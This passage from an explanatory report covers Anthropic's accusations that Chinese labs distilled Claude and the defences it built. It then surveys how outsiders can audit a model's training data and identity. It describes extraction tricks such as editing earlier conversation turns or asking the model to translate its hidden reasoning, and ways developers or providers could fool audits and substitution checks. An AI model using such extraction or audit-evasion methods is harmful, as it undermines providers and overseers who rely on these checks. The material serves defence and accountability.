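A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the White House's April allegations "groundless", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's questions about the June letter. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is common across the industry and that Chinese companies use lawful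 data. He accused Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors. These general denials of wrongdoing do not address the fraudulent accounts or the metadata.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations. The labs it names are competitors, and in its February statement it uses the campaigns to argue for keeping American controls on chip exports. It reasons that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends significantly on what they took from American models, and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. This argument holds only if distillation contributed a lot, which is the part of the case with the least public evidence. Anthropic also loses money by acting on its accusations, because distillers are paying customers. It reportedly gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing their traffic.

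Other critics accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used without permission. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but not to whether Moonshot used fraudulent accounts.

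It is also open to dispute what legal wrong distillation involves. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that training on a model's answers probably does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine, because copyright requires a human author. In February, Anthropic accused the labs of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Evidence for the first two claims alone would probably be enough to show this, so Anthropic might win such a case without proving that anyone trained a model on Claude's answers.

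### Secrecy and countermeasures

Anthropic did not explain in its February statement why it left out the logs. Publishing them could expose the prompts of innocent customers who used the same proxy services, and could show distillers which patterns to avoid. The second risk is realistic, because OpenAI says it has seen new methods designed to evade its defences, and the US agencies say distillers check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures.

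The agencies recommend, among other measures, that providers subtly alter answers to suspected distillation requests so that the answers are less useful for training. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, published in the trade newspaper Digitimes, that the provider would not tell the user. An honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspected could therefore get worse answers without knowing why.

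A provider could also mistake an audit for distillation, because many black-box tests send large numbers of similar prompts, sometimes through several accounts. If the provider then altered its answers, a test for model substitution might flag it even though it was serving the right model, and a membership test might miss a text that the model had memorised.

Anthropic was more open about its defences in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This reduction is measured in reasoning tokens extracted, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers may still be able to collect final answers, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If future student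 models learn from less of Claude's reasoning, they may also be harder to identify using tests that depend on that reasoning.

According to 许, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier parts of a conversation with some Claude models, which had been a way to extract hidden reasoning. A classifier also blocks tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

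The classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, but if only one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt, about half of its flags could be false. Repeated flags on coordinated accounts would be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's description of these measures gave distillers some help in avoiding them. The company said it wanted to show other developers that effective defences were possible, since distillers could otherwise move to less protected models. Records from accounts it has already banned would probably help distillers less than a description of defences still in use, so the risk of evasion is a weaker reason to withhold those records.

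## What would an external audit need besides query access?

A provider's logs can show who collected a model's answers, which no test of another model's outputs can do. Many other disputes depend on facts internal to a company, such as which files it downloaded and when. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should also see the model's weights and the records of how the developer built it.

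### The case for deeper access, and the reply

A query can show that a model does something, for example by getting it to recite a page of a novel. But nobody can try every possible input, so failing to find a behaviour is only weak evidence that it is absent. A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also change the model's answers to them and leave the rest of the model unchanged. An auditor with the complete training data could search it directly for the novel.

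Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the EU in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Still, an outsider can run a query test without permission and repeat it whenever the model changes, sometimes for less than a dollar. Records come from the company under suspicion, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer could falsify its account of the data it used. A query test is a way to check that account, but it still depends on the provider, which can withdraw logprobs, block the auditor or recognise the test.

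An auditor who can query the model and inspect its training records can check the model's outputs against the records. If the records contain no trace of an archive but the model can recite long passages from it, the records are probably incomplete or somebody else supplied the text.

Developers worry that deeper access would leak their weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors write their tests on a mock model and dataset, then running those tests on the real ones while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues argue that non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the same level as the risk from the developer's own employees.

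### Five kinds of modest cooperation

A developer can make outside tests much more reliable, without handing over everything, by committing to a record of its training data before anyone accuses it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The developer hashes every document, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. It gives that string to a third party, who records the date. To show later that a particular document was in a collection of a billion, the developer would need only about 30 hashes.

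A dated commitment removes doubt about whether the developer edited its records after the accusation, but it does not prove that the developer trained on the whole collection, or only on that collection. A search for an exact hash would also miss a copy with one changed comma.

Owners who hide canaries (random strings) in their text can likewise deposit them with a third party before training, along with the method for generating alternatives. Nobody can then claim that the owner picked strings to which the finished model happened to assign high probability. With the developer's help, the third party could also plant canaries in data that the developer is certain to use, to check whether the test can detect anything in this model at all.

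Giving auditors logprobs would remove the sampling error in estimating probabilities from repeated answers. For membership inference, the API would also have to return the probabilities of text that the auditor supplies, which most commercial APIs do not do. Restricting logprobs to auditors would make it harder for rivals to use them to copy the model's final layer.

Access to earlier checkpoints helps separate text the model was trained on from text that is merely easy to predict. Suppose the loss on an archive fell from 2.90 to 2.60 between two checkpoints, while the loss on similar articles the developer had not used fell from 2.95 to 2.80. General improvement would explain about 0.15 of the fall on the archive, leaving the other 0.15 unexplained. The comparison is most useful if the earlier checkpoint dates from before the developer could have collected the archive.

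To help an auditor investigate distillation, a developer could list the models whose outputs it trained on. If its model suspiciously resembles a model that isn't on the list, the auditor could test whether a listed model explains the resemblance. If the list is complete, this removes much of the uncertainty about whether the resemblance comes from a third model. The list can't cover text that unknown models wrote and other people posted on the web.

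### Auditing the claim "we did not train on this archive"

In an invented example, a local newspaper has hidden a random nine-digit identifier in each of its web pages since 2023. A developer says it did not train its latest model on the newspaper's archive and agrees to an audit.

The auditor first sets the null hypothesis that the model never saw the identifiers, whether on the newspaper's site or in somebody else's copy. The auditor then picks 200 pages at random and plans to compare the model's loss on each page's real identifier with its loss on 999 random alternatives. A page counts as a hit if its real identifier has one of the ten lowest losses.

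If the developer's claim is true, the model has a 1% chance of a hit on each page and would average two hits in 200 pages. The chance of eight or more is about 0.1%, and the auditor makes eight the threshold for rejecting the claim. The plan goes to a third party before the test begins. Otherwise, the auditor could choose a threshold after seeing the result to get the desired verdict.

The auditor then runs two controls. The first uses 200 identifiers that the newspaper drew but never published, which should again give about two hits. A much larger number would suggest that the auditor generated the alternatives incorrectly. The second uses canaries that a third party planted in data the developer did use. Suppose 6% of these are hits. If the developer trained on the newspaper's pages in the same way, the test would reach the threshold about 92% of the time.

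The developer could cheat by looking up the real identifiers on the newspaper's website and reporting high losses for them. To prevent this, the developer submits a hash of the model's weights before the auditor sends any text, and the auditor watches the test run on those weights. The test needs 200,000 losses at 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. At $1 per million tokens, the computing would cost $100.

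Suppose the test finds 11 hits. A model that was not trained on the marked pages would produce at least that many about seven times in a million. The result is very strong evidence that the pages reached the training data, but it doesn't show that the developer took them from the newspaper. To investigate that, the auditor would next request the developer's download logs.

Three hits would be unremarkable, because a model that wasn't trained on the archive would produce at least three about a third of the time. The auditor should report that the test found no evidence of training on the archive and give the 92% detection rate. Someone who had put the chance that the claim was false at 10% could lower it to about 1%. But this assumes that the planted canaries are a fair comparison. If the developer's software removed the hidden identifiers and kept the articles, the test would find nothing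 even though the developer had trained on the whole archive.

The audit report should also state which version of the model the auditor tested, what access they had, the results of the controls and how many other tests they tried. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit without knowing its methods and level of access.

### A trusted verifier for a model's outputs

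People may also dispute whether a model produced a particular answer. Finlayson and colleagues propose that a trusted third party settle such disputes using the model's ellipse, the surface on which all its logits lie.

They compare the scheme with message authentication in cryptography, where two parties share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a tag for each message, and the recipient uses it to check the tag. In the proposal, the key is the ellipse, which the developer shares with the verifier. The model's logprobs act as both message and tag, because the verifier can check them directly by testing whether they lie on the ellipse.

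Suppose a user sues over a harmful answer and the provider denies that its model wrote it. The user gives the verifier the saved logprobs, and the verifier checks them without publishing the ellipse. Logprobs that lie on the ellipse would be strong evidence against the provider's denial, because forging them without the ellipse appears impractical for large models.

A forger could still splice genuine logprobs from different conversations. The provider could detect this by keeping a database of all its outputs, but that might be very expensive. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, in which a second model tries to reconstruct the earlier part of the conversation from the later logprobs. If the reconstruction doesn't match the earlier part, somebody has probably tampered with the sequence.

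The verifier also has to be honest, because anyone who knows the ellipse can fake logprobs that pass the check. Users would need far more data than they get now, because checking one token of an answer takes the logprobs of at least as many candidate tokens as the model's hidden dimension, which is often in the thousands.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works with text. Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. Before deployment, the auditor trains a small add-on for each model that watermarks the summaries by favouring a secret set of tokens specific to that model. A later summary with far fewer of those tokens than the claimed model's earlier summaries is evidence of a substitute. The method reliably detected swaps between model families and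 sizes. But it checks only the summary, so a provider could evade it by writing the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

### Proofs of training data

A hash commitment shows which files a developer had, and a proof-of-training-data protocol is meant to show that training on those files produced the finished weights. In the version Choi and colleagues propose, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the training code and the checkpoints saved during training.

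To make a false transcript harder to invent, the developer hashes all the data, adds a random number, and uses the result as the seed for the initial weights and the order of the documents. Changing one document would change the seed and therefore the whole order, so a dishonest developer couldn't easily find a second dataset that fits its existing checkpoints.

The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint fits the documents that supposedly came just before it. For each document, they compute

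memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

This score tends to jump just after the model trains on a document and then decline slowly. If the jump is missing, the developer may have made up the checkpoint or skipped some of the data. Checking 1% of the documents this way and running the tests of the seed and order would together take about 1.3% of the original training compute.

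A developer's claim that it did not train on an archive is harder to verify, because the verifier cannot measure memorisation of documents that the developer left off its list of training data. The verifier has to rerun parts of the training from saved checkpoints and check whether the resulting weights match the developer's. Repeating every step would amount to training the model again. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the same verification problem for a data trust that wants to know whether a developer used anything besides the trust's data.

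Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and divided the run into 18 segments. If a developer hid a book in one segment and the verifier retrained two at random, the verifier would have an 11% chance of choosing the right one. Even then, the verifier might miss the book, because 100,000 tokens would be only 0.02% of a segment of about 490 million. Choi and colleagues tested much larger additions, which made up 5% or 50% of a segment. They state that the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations, and it also does not apply to reinforcement learning.

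The verifier needs suitable hardware for the retraining, and the developer has to disclose its data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests keeping them confidential by having the verifier hold only hashes while the developer supplies the matching files to a computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster runs the checks, cannot communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage.

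### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. In principle, a developer could prove every step of training this way, but doing so would take an enormous amount of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how a finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses. The paper compares this method with earlier systems, including Kaizen and Confidential-DPproof.

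| System | Model | What the developer proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | One training step | 882 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Simple classifier, 41,000 parameters | Training followed a privacy-preserving method | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
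| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion parameters | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 18,000 steps, the number in the GPT-2 run, would take about six months even for the small image classifier.

With zkLLMPoT, the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. The auditor then chooses the text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The developer computes the score and a proof, which the auditor can check in under half a second. The times in the table are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer.

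The score could be the model's loss on a disputed text, which would give an auditor trustworthy losses without the weights. A large test would still be slow. If each of the 200,000 losses in the newspaper audit needed its own 50-second proof, one GPU would take almost four months.

The proof also doesn't show what data the developer used, and a low loss remains as ambiguous as before. It doesn't show that the committed model is the one answering customers, either. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

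*ZKPROV* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to link a model to a dataset that some authority has approved, for example in healthcare, without proving each training step. This could support a developer's claim to have used approved records. It would not by itself support a claim to have used no other data, because a model can have a valid link to one dataset and still have learned from another.

### Secure hardware

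Proving which model a provider is serving takes less computation with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip. The chip hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the hash with a key the manufacturer placed inside it. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved model.

This would help with substitutions that are hard to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of several models, but the classifiers were only about 50% accurate at telling 8-bit copies from the originals, no better than guessing. A hash of the weights would differ even if a single weight had changed. Cai and colleagues report that secure hardware slows a model down less than zero-knowledge proofs do, but it requires particular chips and a provider willing to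 use them.

Attestation also moves some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer. If someone with physical access can extract the signing key, they can certify any model, and the provider under audit may well own the chips. For a closed model, the auditor must also get the correct hash from the developer. A hash of the finished weights doesn't show what data they were trained on, although a developer could run the training itself on secure hardware and record which files were used.

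### What the law requires

Most of these methods depend on the developer's consent, but European law now requires some disclosure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content, partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Under the template, developers list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, and small companies give a shorter list. A local newspaper could be missing from the list even if the developer had used all its articles. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

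The Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers than the public. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

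The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An author with suggestive test results could therefore complain to the office, which can ask for the records, and an employee could report a dataset that no output test would reveal. But the office may have time for only a few such cases, because its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

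California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It does not have to list individual works, so an author would usually learn what kinds of data a developer used but not whether their book was included.

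### Discovery and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A lawsuit can produce more detail. In discovery, when American litigants obtain evidence from each other, a plaintiff can demand relevant documents, question employees under oath and ask to inspect data. In one lawsuit that authors brought against OpenAI, the company agreed in 2024 to let the plaintiffs' representatives inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access.

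Discovery is expensive, and a judge can limit it to what is relevant and proportionate. A complaint must make a plausible case, or the judge may dismiss it before the plaintiff sees any records. Output statistics could be most useful at this early stage, because the plaintiff does not yet need to prove the claim. Even during litigation, trade secrets, privacy law or contracts may keep training data closed, as Ertan and colleagues point out.

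The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and admissions showing that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and had later bought and scanned printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The distinction depended on where the files came from and why the company kept them. A membership test would not have helped establish either fact, because the model's answers could be the same whatever the files' source or purpose. Ertan and colleagues expect technical evidence to matter more in future cases where the developer makes no such admissions.
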